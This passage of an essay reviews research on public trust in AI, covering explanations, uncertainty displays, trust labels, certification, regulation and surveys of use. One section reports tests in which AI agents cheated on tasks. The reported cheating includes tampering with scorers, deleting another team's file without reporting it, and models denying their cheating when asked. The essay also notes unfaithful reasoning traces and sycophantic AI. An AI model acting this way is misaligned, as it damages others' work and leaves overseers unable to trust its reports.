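Trust rises by half for both doctors, although the diagnoses are no better. Even if engineers had perfected all nine characteristics, Evans's trust would have risen by only 36% with the old interface, because the system's average score was already 0.736. Raising accuracy from 90% to 100% would have increased her trust by about 2%.

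If the manufacturer raised accountability from 0% to 100%, Farouk's trust would more than double, while Evans's would rise by about a fifth. So even in this simple model, the effect of greater trustworthiness on trust depends on who is judging the system and which of its qualities has improved.

An interface can affect how trustworthy a system is. Stanton and Jensen treat the number of errors people make as part of user experience. If the old screen led doctors to misread a 10% risk as 1% and the new one prevents this, the system is safer to depend on and they are right to trust it more. If the designers changed only the colours, the extra trust is unwarranted, but the formula gives the same result in both cases.

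A low trust potential can sometimes be useful. Stanton and Jensen describe experiments in which people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them. Most people guess that each number is two more than the last and test only sequences that fit this guess, so they never learn that any increasing numbers would do. People who were less trusting by nature, or whom the researchers had made distrustful, more often tried sequences that broke their own rule. Similarly, a distrustful doctor may be more likely to test a tool on cases where she expects it to fail, and so find cues that a trusting colleague would miss.

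### Explanations

The cue that guidelines and researchers most often recommend is an explanation of how a system reached its answer. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Their abstract describes this correlation as moderate, but it is weak on the paper's own scale, where weak means 0.1 to 0.3. The results also varied more between studies than chance would explain, and their spread suggests that the true correlation is close to zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others.

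These figures measure how much people trusted a system, not whether their trust matched its performance. The difference matters because a good explanation should sometimes reduce trust. Suppose explanations raise people's trust in each of ten good systems by 10 points and lower it in each of ten bad ones by 10. The average change is zero, even though trust moved in the right direction every time. A weak average correlation could therefore mean that explanations do very little, or that they help people tell good systems from bad ones. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who argue that interpretable models may produce distrust as well as trust, and that these models are meant to let users decide which is appropriate.

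Atf and Lewis also borrow a distinction between "trust empowerment" (giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide) and "trust enforcement" (selecting information that will make them trust). Their analysis covers both. A company that explains only its system's successes may increase trust more than one that also explains the failures, so a high correlation between explainability and trust would not necessarily be good.

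Explanations can also be less relevant than they look. Atf and Lewis cite research by Miles Turpin, who found that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out may not reflect the real reasons for their answers. A doctor can therefore find the reasoning persuasive without learning how the model arrived at the diagnosis.

People may also pay more attention to who made a system than to how it works. In a Viennese project that Atf and Lewis describe, local people helped create a digital platform that showed their personal carbon footprints. They appreciated its detailed account of the data and calculations, but this hardly affected whether they intended to use it. They trusted it largely because they believed that researchers had built it, not a profit-seeking company. Knowing who built the platform is reasonable evidence of the makers' intentions, but it would not have helped users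 find an error in the calculations.

### Telling people about a system's limits

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether people trust an AI system more appropriately when they know its weaknesses. They recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom and showed each one 15 images of skin lesions with an AI system's assessments. Each assessment included scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the reliability of the prediction, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy.

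Before the participants started, one group received basic information and no examples. Three other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned of a serious weakness in the system. Slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the system's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

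Knowing about this weakness did not reduce trust. On a combined rating of trust and trustworthiness, the group that learned of it, which had also seen examples, averaged about 73, compared with 67 for the group with only basic information. Another group saw the same kinds of example without the warning and averaged about 71, which was not significantly different from either. The warning may therefore have had little effect, and the experiment cannot show whether people took it as a sign of honesty or were impressed by a fuller introduction.

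It is less clear whether trust became better matched to performance. Ventura and colleagues compared participants' ratings with six measures of how well the system performed. For three of the six, the gap between trust and performance differed significantly between the warned group and the group given basic information. A warning that small distortions can change a prediction does not identify which of the 15 predictions are wrong, so it gave people little help in deciding when to trust the system.

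The particular images people saw seemed to matter more. Ventura and colleagues divided the images into five sets, and which set a participant saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance. They suggest that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But much of this figure could arise even if participants noticed nothing. If everyone rated every prediction 70, their ratings would be 20 points off on a set where the system was right 90% of the time and would match performance on a set where it was right 70% of the time. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, which is better evidence of how much people noticed.

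Participants' trust did not become better calibrated as they went through the 15 images. This is unsurprising, since they could see how sure the system was but never learned which lesions were melanomas.

### Showing a model's doubts

A developer can also show how uncertain a system is about each answer, which could remind people that it makes mistakes and tell them when to be careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways to do this. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw individual words shaded by the model's uncertainty about them, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the internet before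 deciding.

Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% for the group that saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose from about 83% to 89% when the model was right, and from about 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so people followed the model more but got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Showing people uncertainty scores for each step of the model's reasoning did not change how often they agreed with it, but they checked its answers less. They searched the internet for about 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group shown no uncertainty scores, and followed fewer links. Checking less can be sensible if people still check the answers that need it. There was some sign that they did, since they searched for 34% of the questions the model got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. However, none of the uncertainty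 displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 66% with no display and between 62% and 65% with one.

One reason may be that the scores were poor cues. Villavicencio and colleagues used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, and language models often give wrong answers with high confidence. They did not select answers for having good uncertainty scores, because they wanted the experiment to resemble real use. Accurate scores might have worked better. The questions were also hard enough that even careful checking did not always help. One participant who reported searching thoroughly and feeling very confident got only half of the answers right.

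These displays changed what people did, but participants' confidence in the model's answers and their trust in the system at the end did not differ significantly between the groups. Scores for the whole answer or for each step also made people less confident in their own answers. This may be an improvement, since people in every group were overconfident. On average they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 while getting roughly a third of the questions wrong.

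Some participants realised that the model could invent things when a few of the links in its answers happened not to work. A broken link was easy to notice and probably a relevant cue. If a developer removed the broken links without correcting the medical errors, the answers would look more trustworthy and users would lose a useful warning.

### When honesty lowers trust

The British participants did not trust the skin-lesion system less after learning of its weakness, but other disclosures can reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants trusted people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI less than those that did not.

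These experiments concern trust in the person who uses AI, not in the AI system, but they are still a problem for the idea that greater trustworthiness leads to greater trust. Suppose two accountants use the same AI system to prepare equally good reports, and only one tells his clients. He is more honest, and honesty is part of trustworthiness, yet his clients are likely to trust him less because the disclosure worries them. The other accountant's clients have no such cue and may assume that he did the work himself.

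If accountants who use AI tend to make more mistakes, the clients are right to take its use into account. But they are wrong to compare an accountant who discloses using AI with an imaginary one who works without it, when the real alternative is someone who uses it secretly. A client who knew that nine in ten accountants use AI would have little reason to prefer one who had not mentioned it.

The penalty also affects which cues people receive in future. An accountant who expects to lose clients by being open has a reason to keep quiet, and so does a developer who is considering publishing a system's failures. If many of them keep quiet, the public has less information for judging anyone. A rule requiring everyone to disclose would remove the advantage of silence, if it were enforced.

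### Cheating that users rarely see

Users can barely see some of the most important differences between AI systems. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents are systems that carry out work for a user, such as writing and running software. An agent cheats if it takes a shortcut that makes a task look finished, such as tampering with the program that scores its work, or if it crosses a boundary it should have respected.

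*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which researchers ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. In one case, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The person who had asked for more space would have seen only the extra space.

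Users may miss most of this cheating, as they may miss a chatbot's errors. If a user gives each of these two models 100 tasks, she might notice only one in twenty cases of cheating. At the rates seen in the tests, she would then find about three cases from Gemini 3.8 Flash and probably none from GPT-6.2 Astra. Real tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the 25 scenarios did, which would make the difference even harder to see.

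Other cues would not help her much more. The brand would help a little, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But it would not help her choose among Google's models, because Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. She could also ask the model whether it had cheated. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

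Gray Swan's published results give a relevant cue to anyone who looks for them. But a user still has to hear of the tracker, find out which model her product uses, and decide which of the tracker's 17 tests matter to her. A model's score for cheating, for instance, does not show how well it resists requests for help with biological weapons. If she does none of this, she would probably not trust a model more even if its developer cut its cheating rate from 60% to 1%.

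## Whether labels, certification and regulation raise trust

Few users will look up test results like Gray Swan's, but a seller could print a summary of them on the product. Policymakers hope that labels, certificates and laws will give people a visible reason to trust AI systems they cannot test themselves. These tools are meant to support the second link in the guidelines' argument, that people notice when a system is trustworthy.

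### A traffic light for AI products

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) asked 100 adults in Germany and Austria to each rate 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Every product had a picture and an invented brand logo, and half also had an advertising slogan. Twelve carried a traffic-light label and four had no label, with the labels assigned at random. Participants had read short descriptions of the seven requirements in the European guidelines, and knew that red, yellow and green meant low, intermediate and high compliance with them.

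Trust, acceptance and intention to use the product all rose as the label went from red to yellow to green. Participants also said they would pay more for a product with a better label. The increase was smallest from red to yellow and larger for a step up to green. Slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through." made no difference, so people were not responding to just any favourable message. The labels did not change people's opinions of the brands, although participants had seen each logo with its product only once.

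The evidence that the labels had an effect is very strong, but the experiment made them hard to ignore. Participants had just learned what the colours meant, and they saw little else besides a picture and a logo. A real shopper also sees prices, reviews and features, and may not notice a label. Participants also didn't spend money or use a product.

People who trusted AI more in general responded more strongly to the labels, trusting products with green labels more and those with red labels less than other participants did. Lee and See similarly suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. But Pfeuffer warns that people who already gave low ratings had little room to go lower when they saw a red label.

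Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow label. Pfeuffer considers this a bias, because nothing they knew about these products justified an intermediate rating. Such a guess is reasonable when labels are missing by chance, as they were here, but not when companies choose whether to display them. Suppose average trust is 1.5 for red products and 2.5 for both yellow and unlabelled ones. The maker of a red product can then gain a full point by leaving the label off. Pfeuffer therefore recommends making graded labels compulsory.

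### Seals of approval

Most proposed certificates have only one level, so a product is either certified or not. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) report three experiments in which a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them. A label that listed the principles behind it worked better than one that did not. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, also found positive results in a survey of 302 people.

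De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled systems less and were less inclined to use them, even though the unlabelled systems had not become any worse. This loss of trust is reasonable if most uncertified systems would fail the test, but it is unfair to a small company that has a good system but cannot afford an audit.

Other researchers have found little or no benefit. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study whose plan was published before data collection, found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood this kind least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also reports demand for certification, citing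 surveys in which about 71% of investors who had used automated financial advisers called it very important when choosing one.

One proposed explanation for the mixed results is that labels help most when people are undecided. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a "tipping point" theory, in which a label has the most effect when a system is moderately trustworthy and less at either extreme. Hospital patients, for example, might ignore a seal on a tool they already trust or on one that was just in the news for a fatal error. The theory is plausible, but researchers have mainly used it to interpret results they already had.

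### The word "trustworthy"

A government or company could also simply call its AI trustworthy. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people online a text about guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants then judged three scenarios involving AI that assists drivers and answered eight questions about accepting such technology. The 2025 study was also preregistered.

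Dorsch and Deroy predicted that people who read about "trustworthy" AI would hold it less accountable, blame it less and accept it less overall, but found no significant difference on any of these measures. The two groups were also similarly confident about driving with the AI (3.42 and 3.50 out of 5) and similarly inclined to use it.

The groups differed significantly on only two of the eight questions about acceptance, both times in the opposite direction to the predictions. People in the "trustworthy" group thought the AI would be easier to learn to use, and were more likely to agree that it cared about people's well-being. The first result only just reached significance. If the wording had no real effect and the eight answers were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁸). The second is harder to attribute to chance, but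 this group had read that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so they may have been repeating the text.

Every participant read about either trustworthy or reliable AI, so we cannot tell from the study whether calling AI trustworthy is better than using neither word. The results do suggest that "trustworthy" has little advantage over "reliable". Philosophers who want policymakers to speak only of "reliable AI" can reasonably reply that the change would lose little public support. The results may differ from Pfeuffer's partly because her participants compared products with different labels, while Dorsch and Deroy's each read only one description.

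### Signals without trustworthiness

All these experiments show that signals can raise trust, but not whether trustworthiness does, because researchers changed only what people read or saw about a system. Pfeuffer's fridges did not exist, so those rated green could not have been more trustworthy than those rated red. A dishonest company that printed a green light on a bad product would have gained as much trust as an honest company that had earned one.

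Pfeuffer used invented products to study perceived trustworthiness separately from actual trustworthiness. That design suits the study's purpose, but it limits what policymakers can conclude. A label makes trust depend on trustworthiness only if good systems get it more often than bad ones. To test that, researchers would have to vary both the label and the system, as in Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust.

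A later experiment by Wischnewski and three colleagues, *Certified But Imperfect* (2026), comes closer to such a test. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, the 644 participants trusted certified systems more before using them, but this advantage faded with use. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust in it. If these results hold more widely, a certificate influences people most before they have tried a system, and certifying a bad system will eventually damage trust in it, but only if users can see its errors.

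Labels can also reduce trust that a system does not deserve. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a preregistered study from 2026, tested warnings on a flattering AI system with 2,610 people. Telling participants only that they were dealing with AI had no detectable effect. Warning them that the system was sycophantic reduced trust in its morality by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. Both effects are small. About 57% of people who saw no label trusted the system's morality more than the average person who saw the warning did. The warnings had only a limited effect on how much the system's advice influenced people.

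### What a label conveys

Suppose that a fifth of certified systems fail the standard they are supposed to meet. A buyer who chooses a certified system then has an 80% chance of getting one that meets it. How much the certificate helps her depends on the share of all systems that meet the standard. If 40% do, choosing a certified system doubles her chance of getting a good one compared with choosing at random. If 80% do, her chance is the same either way.

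In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people use imperfect labels. Their experiment builds on the economic idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

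Some participants saw an accuracy rating for each system. All the good systems had a high rating, but so did a third of the bad ones, because a system can do well on a test and badly in practice. The more bad systems there were, the more likely it was that a highly rated system was bad.

| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high rating | Share of these that are good | Right answers from a system chosen at random | Right answers from a highly rated system |
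|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 87.5% | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 66.7% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 | 4 | 25.0% | 22.5% | 33.8% |

Erlei and colleagues expected, based on earlier research, that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. When six of the ten systems are bad, the rating makes delegation worthwhile, because a highly rated system is right 65% of the time. When nine are bad, even a highly rated system is much worse than answering alone. Whether the same rating from the same test would justify trust therefore depends on how many systems in the market are bad.

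Participants mostly avoided systems with low ratings and made better decisions as a result, although the benefit shrank when most systems were bad. But the ratings did not make them delegate more often. Other participants saw enough information to identify every good system, yet they delegated only about 58% of their decisions and earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating to a good system.

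Labels may also affect which systems companies make. In the experiment, a good system was worth an average of 27 coins per decision and a bad one 4.5. A buyer who could not tell them apart would pay up to 20.25 coins if three in ten were bad (0.7 × 27 + 0.3 × 4.5), but only 13.5 if six in ten were. If a good system costs 18 coins to provide, its maker can stay in business in the first market but not in the second. When makers of good systems leave, the remaining systems are worse on average, and buyers will pay even less. An accurate label could prevent this by letting makers of good systems charge more. Certification would then reward companies for being trustworthy, which is a strong argument for it even if it doesn't increase trust in AI overall.

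### Evidence from public services

People often cannot avoid dealing with a tax office or court that uses AI, the way they can avoid buying a smart fridge. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in such public services to see whether the proposed AI Act was likely to increase it. Their searches in April 2022 found 541 papers, of which 33 were relevant empirical studies. Only nine of these examined what affects citizens' trust in public institutions that use AI, and none included European Union citizens. The Commission therefore had almost no direct evidence about Europeans when it predicted how they would respond. Pfeuffer has since studied Germans and Austrians, but as consumers rather than as users of public services.

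Two of the nine papers describe experiments that Naomi Aoki conducted in Japan. One concerned an AI system that helps draw up nursing care plans. Participants who were assured that a human would still be involved in the decision were more likely than the others to trust an AI-assisted plan over one made without AI. Telling people why the government wanted to use AI had no clear effect.

This supports the guidelines' requirement of human oversight, but the participants were responding to an assurance that a human was involved. Laux and colleagues point out that this assurance might raise trust just as much if the human had little influence on the decision. Suppose an official has to review 200 care plans a day. She has about two minutes for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. The government could truthfully say that a human is involved, and citizens would trust the plans more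 than they should.

In Aoki's other experiment, people trusted government chatbots less to answer questions about raising children than about sorting waste or paying taxes, perhaps because advising parents requires more tact and judgement. Laux and colleagues note that the proposed AI Act treated neither parental support nor waste collection as high-risk. A general law may therefore do little to reassure people about the particular services that worry them.

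Experiments using descriptions of AI projects and companies also give limited support to the idea that people trust AI because it follows rules. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* (Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest) presents two survey experiments as evidence of "the limits of communicating trustworthiness" to citizens. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) asked people about imaginary companies that differed in five ways, including their use of standards and guidelines, and found that transparency and benevolence affected trust most. A company may therefore gain more trust by explaining its technology clearly and appearing to care about society than by following strict standards.

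### Why people must trust the regulator

A citizen who cannot judge an AI system usually cannot judge an audit of it either. Laux and colleagues argue that such a citizen has to trust the auditor and the law that gives the auditor its powers. This argument fits the finding that seals worked only for people who trusted the issuer.

Auditors may not deserve this trust. Under the proposed Act, developers would pay the outside auditors that assessed their systems, and could apparently choose which one to use. Developers would tend to prefer auditors that approve more systems, so stricter auditors would have to relax their standards or lose business. Laux and colleagues expect this danger to grow if auditors come to get most of their income from a few large developers. The Act required auditors to be independent, but this requirement would not remove the financial incentive to be lenient.

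A public regulator with no customers can still become less trustworthy. Game theorists study this problem as an "inspection game". Suppose safety testing costs a developer €1 million, and the fine for skipping it is €5 million. If the regulator inspects half of all developers each year, the expected fine for skipping the tests is €2.5 million, so a developer who cares only about money will do them. After inspectors find nothing wrong for several years, the government saves money by cutting inspections to one developer in ten. The expected fine falls to €0.5 million, and skipping the tests becomes cheaper than doing them. The law and the product labels have not changed, but people who still trust the products are relying on inspections that mostly no longer happen.

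Strict controls can also make people more suspicious by drawing attention to risks. When a rule requires companies to test their software for racial bias, people learn that such software can be biased. A study of public attitudes to data science in the British government, included in Laux and colleagues' review, warned that consulting people could reduce their trust if it drew attention to too many hypothetical risks. The AI Act makes this problem more likely by calling the systems it controls most strictly "high-risk".

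The effect of announcing a regulation on trust depends on what people already believe. Suppose a patient has never thought about the dangers of diagnostic software and assumes it is 95% likely to be safe. She lowers her estimate to 80% when she hears that the law classes it as high-risk, then raises it to 90% when she learns that it has passed the required assessment. She ends up trusting the software less than before, although regulation may have made it safer. Her neighbour, who had read about the dangers and started at 60%, might end up trusting it more than before.

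### Trust in people and institutions

Some people may be readier to trust AI because they trust other people, companies or the government. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study in which people with more trust in others also trusted AI more. In research from Taiwan, people with more confidence in government and corporations were more willing to accept AI. These are correlations, and they might arise because generally optimistic people answer all such questions favourably. In an American survey that Laux and colleagues describe, however, people's trust in particular organisations to manage AI did not predict whether they supported its development.

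Comparisons between countries give the opposite result. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) examined surveys from 38 countries and found that people trusted AI less in countries where they trusted each other more (a correlation of −0.35). One explanation is that AI seems more attractive where people expect officials and strangers to cheat them.

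The two findings are compatible. Suppose that in one country people who trust others give AI a trust score of 50 and everyone else gives it 40, while in a second country the scores are 70 and 60. In both countries, people who trust others trust AI more. But if 70% of people in the first country trust others and only 20% in the second do, the average scores are 47 and 62, so AI scores lower in the country where more people trust others. Something else, such as distrust of officials or different experience of technology, must explain the second country's higher scores.

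In either case, attitudes to people and institutions have little to do with how well a particular AI system works. People in one country could trust a chatbot more than people in another, even if it works no better there. A government that its citizens distrust may gain little by certifying AI itself, and might do better to leave certification to a body they already trust. In the American survey, that would have been university researchers, whom people trusted more than technology companies or the federal government to manage AI in the public interest.

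## Whether people use what they trust

Even if a better product or a credible certificate increases people's trust in AI, the guidelines' argument also depends on people using the AI they trust. The economic case for trustworthy AI does too, because developers recover the cost of safety only if it brings them users. Operators of the simulated dairy mostly used the automation they trusted, but they had no employer or deadline to consider.

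### Studies that link trust with use

Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025), in *Propensity Matters*, asked 105 people in Switzerland, all but one of them students, about ChatGPT. People who trusted it more intended more strongly to use it (standardised coefficient 0.33), but trust accounted for only 10.7% of the variation in intention. Karg and colleagues had expected a stronger effect and suggest that usefulness and ease of use may matter more.

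In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with some funding from the consulting firm KPMG. People's trust in AI correlated at 0.48 with how often they used it, and employees' trust in AI at work correlated at 0.46 with how often they used it there. Trust therefore accounts for a little over a fifth of the variation in use. Trust correlated much more strongly with approval of AI, at 0.70, perhaps because approving takes no effort.

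*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from studies of more than 119,000 people, found that people were, on average, slightly reluctant to accept AI in place of a human, and that this reluctance has decreased over time. Acceptance also depended on the system's capability, role and range of expertise, and on how human it seemed. But the meta-analysis counts as "acceptance" both the decision to use AI and favourable attitudes towards it, including the belief that it is reliable and comfort with relying on it. A feature that increased acceptance might have increased only trust, so the overall result cannot show whether trust leads to use.

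### What a questionnaire can show

When people report their trust in AI and their intention to use it on the same questionnaire, the stated intention is weak evidence of what they will do. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. If this tendency accounts for a quarter of the variation in each set of answers, trust and intention will correlate at 0.25, not far below the Swiss result, even if trust has no effect on intention.

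People also don't always do what they intend. A student may plan to revise with ChatGPT and never open it, while her sceptical friend uses it the night before a deadline. Gillespie and colleagues asked how often people used AI, which is closer to measuring behaviour. But they measured trust partly by asking how willing people were to rely on AI's output and share information with it, and someone who does both every day is unlikely to say she is unwilling.

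Using AI can also lead people to trust it. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports a poll that the public relations firm Edelman ran in October 2025 with about 1,000 people in each of five countries. In four of them (Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States), trust was 36 to 45 percentage points higher among users who said generative AI had significantly improved their understanding of complex ideas than among those who had noticed no real effect. Some of these people probably tried AI first and came to trust it because it helped them.

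A better study would measure trust first and then record what people did over the following weeks. Better still, researchers could run an experiment in which they increase trust in a randomly chosen group, for example by showing them honest test results, and see whether that group used the system more than the others did.

### When trust and behaviour disagree

Some people follow AI advice they say they distrust. Everett and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint by Scott Claessens and others, who compared moral advice from AI and from humans in different cultures. Participants said they trusted the AI advisers less, but they revised their judgements about as much after AI advice as after human advice.

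This need not be inconsistent, because a person can find an argument convincing without trusting its source, just as she can accept a proof from a known liar after checking each step. However, Everett and colleagues cite a study by Landes, Francis and Everett in which AI advice persuaded people even without good reasons, so the quality of the arguments is not the full explanation. Low stakes may also play a part, since changing one's mind about a moral question in an experiment usually has no consequences for the participant.

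Other people say they trust a system but do not use it. Everett and colleagues suggest this can happen when people are anxious about new technology or think the risks are high. They cite research on university teachers and ChatGPT, insurance chatbots, and AI travel planning. This pattern fits Mayer and colleagues' proposal that people act on trust only when it exceeds the risk they perceive.

People may also have no chance to use what they trust. Gillespie and colleagues asked each person about AI in general or about one of three applications, assigned at random.

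| Application | Willing to trust it | Had experience of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI in healthcare | 52% | 18% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 50% |
| AI in human resources | 42% | 21% |

People trusted medical AI more than the other applications, even though they had encountered it least. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, but hospitals decide whether their patients have access to a diagnostic tool. Increasing patients' trust in medical AI would therefore do little to increase its use unless it also influenced what hospitals buy.

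### Why people use AI without trusting it

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66% of people used AI at least every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Even if everyone who trusted AI used it, at least 20% of people must have used it while unwilling to trust it or unsure. The figures don't establish a similar minimum for weekly use, because only 38% used AI every week, and all of them could have trusted it.

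Convenience is one reason people use AI they do not trust. Among employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools, and 72% admitted they had put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI. Some also feel pressure to use it, and almost half worried about being left behind if they did not. Among people who distrusted AI in Edelman's poll, 71% of British people and 67% of Americans felt that generative AI was being forced on them.

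Some people use AI without knowing it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 90% of people used social media, but 47% did not know that it relies on AI. If people do not know this, their use of social media cannot be a sign that they trust AI.

A person can also use a system she distrusts if she can check its work quickly. Suppose it takes her ten minutes to write a routine letter and two minutes to check a draft from a chatbot. If 60% of the drafts are good enough to send and she rewrites the rest from scratch, a letter takes her six minutes on average (2 + 0.4 × 10). The chatbot saves her time as long as more than 20% of its drafts are usable. If checking took nine minutes, as it might for a letter full of legal citations, more than 90% would have to be usable. To save much time, she would have to send some drafts unchecked, which requires trust.

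However, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 42% did so at least sometimes. Some presumably trusted it, while others may have had no time to check or decided that a mistake would not matter. Over half said using AI had led them to make mistakes in their work.

### Trust and use since 2022

Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. They asked different people each time, so the figures show changes in the population rather than in individuals.

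| Average across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Considered AI systems trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Were willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Felt worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Used AI at work (employees) | 54% | 67% |
| Worked for an organisation that used AI (employees) | 34% | 71% |

Use of AI grew while trust in it fell, which is hard to explain if lack of trust is the main limit on uptake. But the first three rows exclude generative AI, because the 2022 survey did not ask about it. Much of the growth in use probably came from chatbots, so people may have lost trust in one kind of AI while starting to use another.

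The questions about trust in AI at work match the questions about use more closely. Average trust fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. In the United States, employees' use rose from 37% to 66% while their trust barely changed (4.1 to 4.2). In the United Kingdom, use rose from 37% to 60% while trust fell slightly, from 4.1 to 4.0.

The same figures contain some evidence for the link, though, because use generally grew most in the countries where trust held up best. Across the 17 countries, the change in employees' use correlates at about 0.75 with the change in their trust, and at about 0.6 without the two extreme cases, Japan and the United States. In Japan, trust fell from 4.2 to 3.6 and use rose by only 2 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because use was already 89% in China and India in 2022, which left little room for growth there. It is also unclear whether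 falling trust discouraged use or people who used AI more found reasons to keep trusting it.

Later surveys suggest that trust has recovered in some places. Edelman asked people to rate their trust in AI on a nine-point scale and counted the top four points as trust. It separately asked employees how often they used AI in their jobs.

| October 2025 | Trust AI | Change since November 2023 | Embrace its growing use | Use it at work at least weekly |
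|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | +9 | 54% | 60% |
| Brazil | 67% | +14 | 35% | 61% |
| Germany | 39% | +6 | 16% | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | +10 | 18% | 37% |
| United States | 32% | +2 | 17% | 37% |

The American change is small enough to be due to chance. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also found that Americans were turning against AI even as they found more uses for it and recognised its practical benefits. In Japan, by contrast, trust rose with use, and ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of users in a year.

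### The same products in different countries

Trust in AI differs between countries even though people in many of them use the same few products, which suggests that trust doesn't depend only on a product's properties. Morning Consult found that net trust (the share of people who trust AI minus the share who distrust it) averaged about +50 points in Africa, South America and Asia, while nearly all the distrust was in rich English-speaking countries. Poor performance is unlikely to explain that distrust, because language models generally work at least as well in English as in other languages.

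Gillespie and colleagues found a similar divide. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI and 80% used it at least every few months, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Countries where people trust AI more also tend to use it more, but the relationship is loose. Trust was 20 points higher in China than in Brazil in Edelman's poll, but employees in the two countries were equally likely to use AI every week. Finnish employees trusted AI at work less than Dutch employees did (3.6 against 4.0 out of 7), but more of them used it (57% against 49%).

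People in different countries do not all use the same AI products, which may explain some of China's enthusiasm for AI. Chinese people mostly use Chinese systems, and people tend to trust companies from their own country. Edelman (2026) found that 90% of people in China trusted companies based there, while 73% trusted foreign ones. But this tendency makes the contrast between Brazil and the United States more puzzling. Both countries rely heavily on American AI, and 60% of Americans trusted American companies, while only 53% of Brazilians trusted foreign ones. These figures would suggest greater trust in AI in the United States, yet Brazilians were about twice as likely to trust it.

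Laws differ too, and a product may deserve more trust in a country that punishes its maker for harm. But strict laws do not seem to produce the most trust. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, trust was highest in Nigeria, India and Egypt and fairly low in much of the European Union, although most of the AI Act's requirements had not yet taken effect. People's faith in their government may matter more than the content of its laws. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was confidence in existing safeguards combined with confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI.

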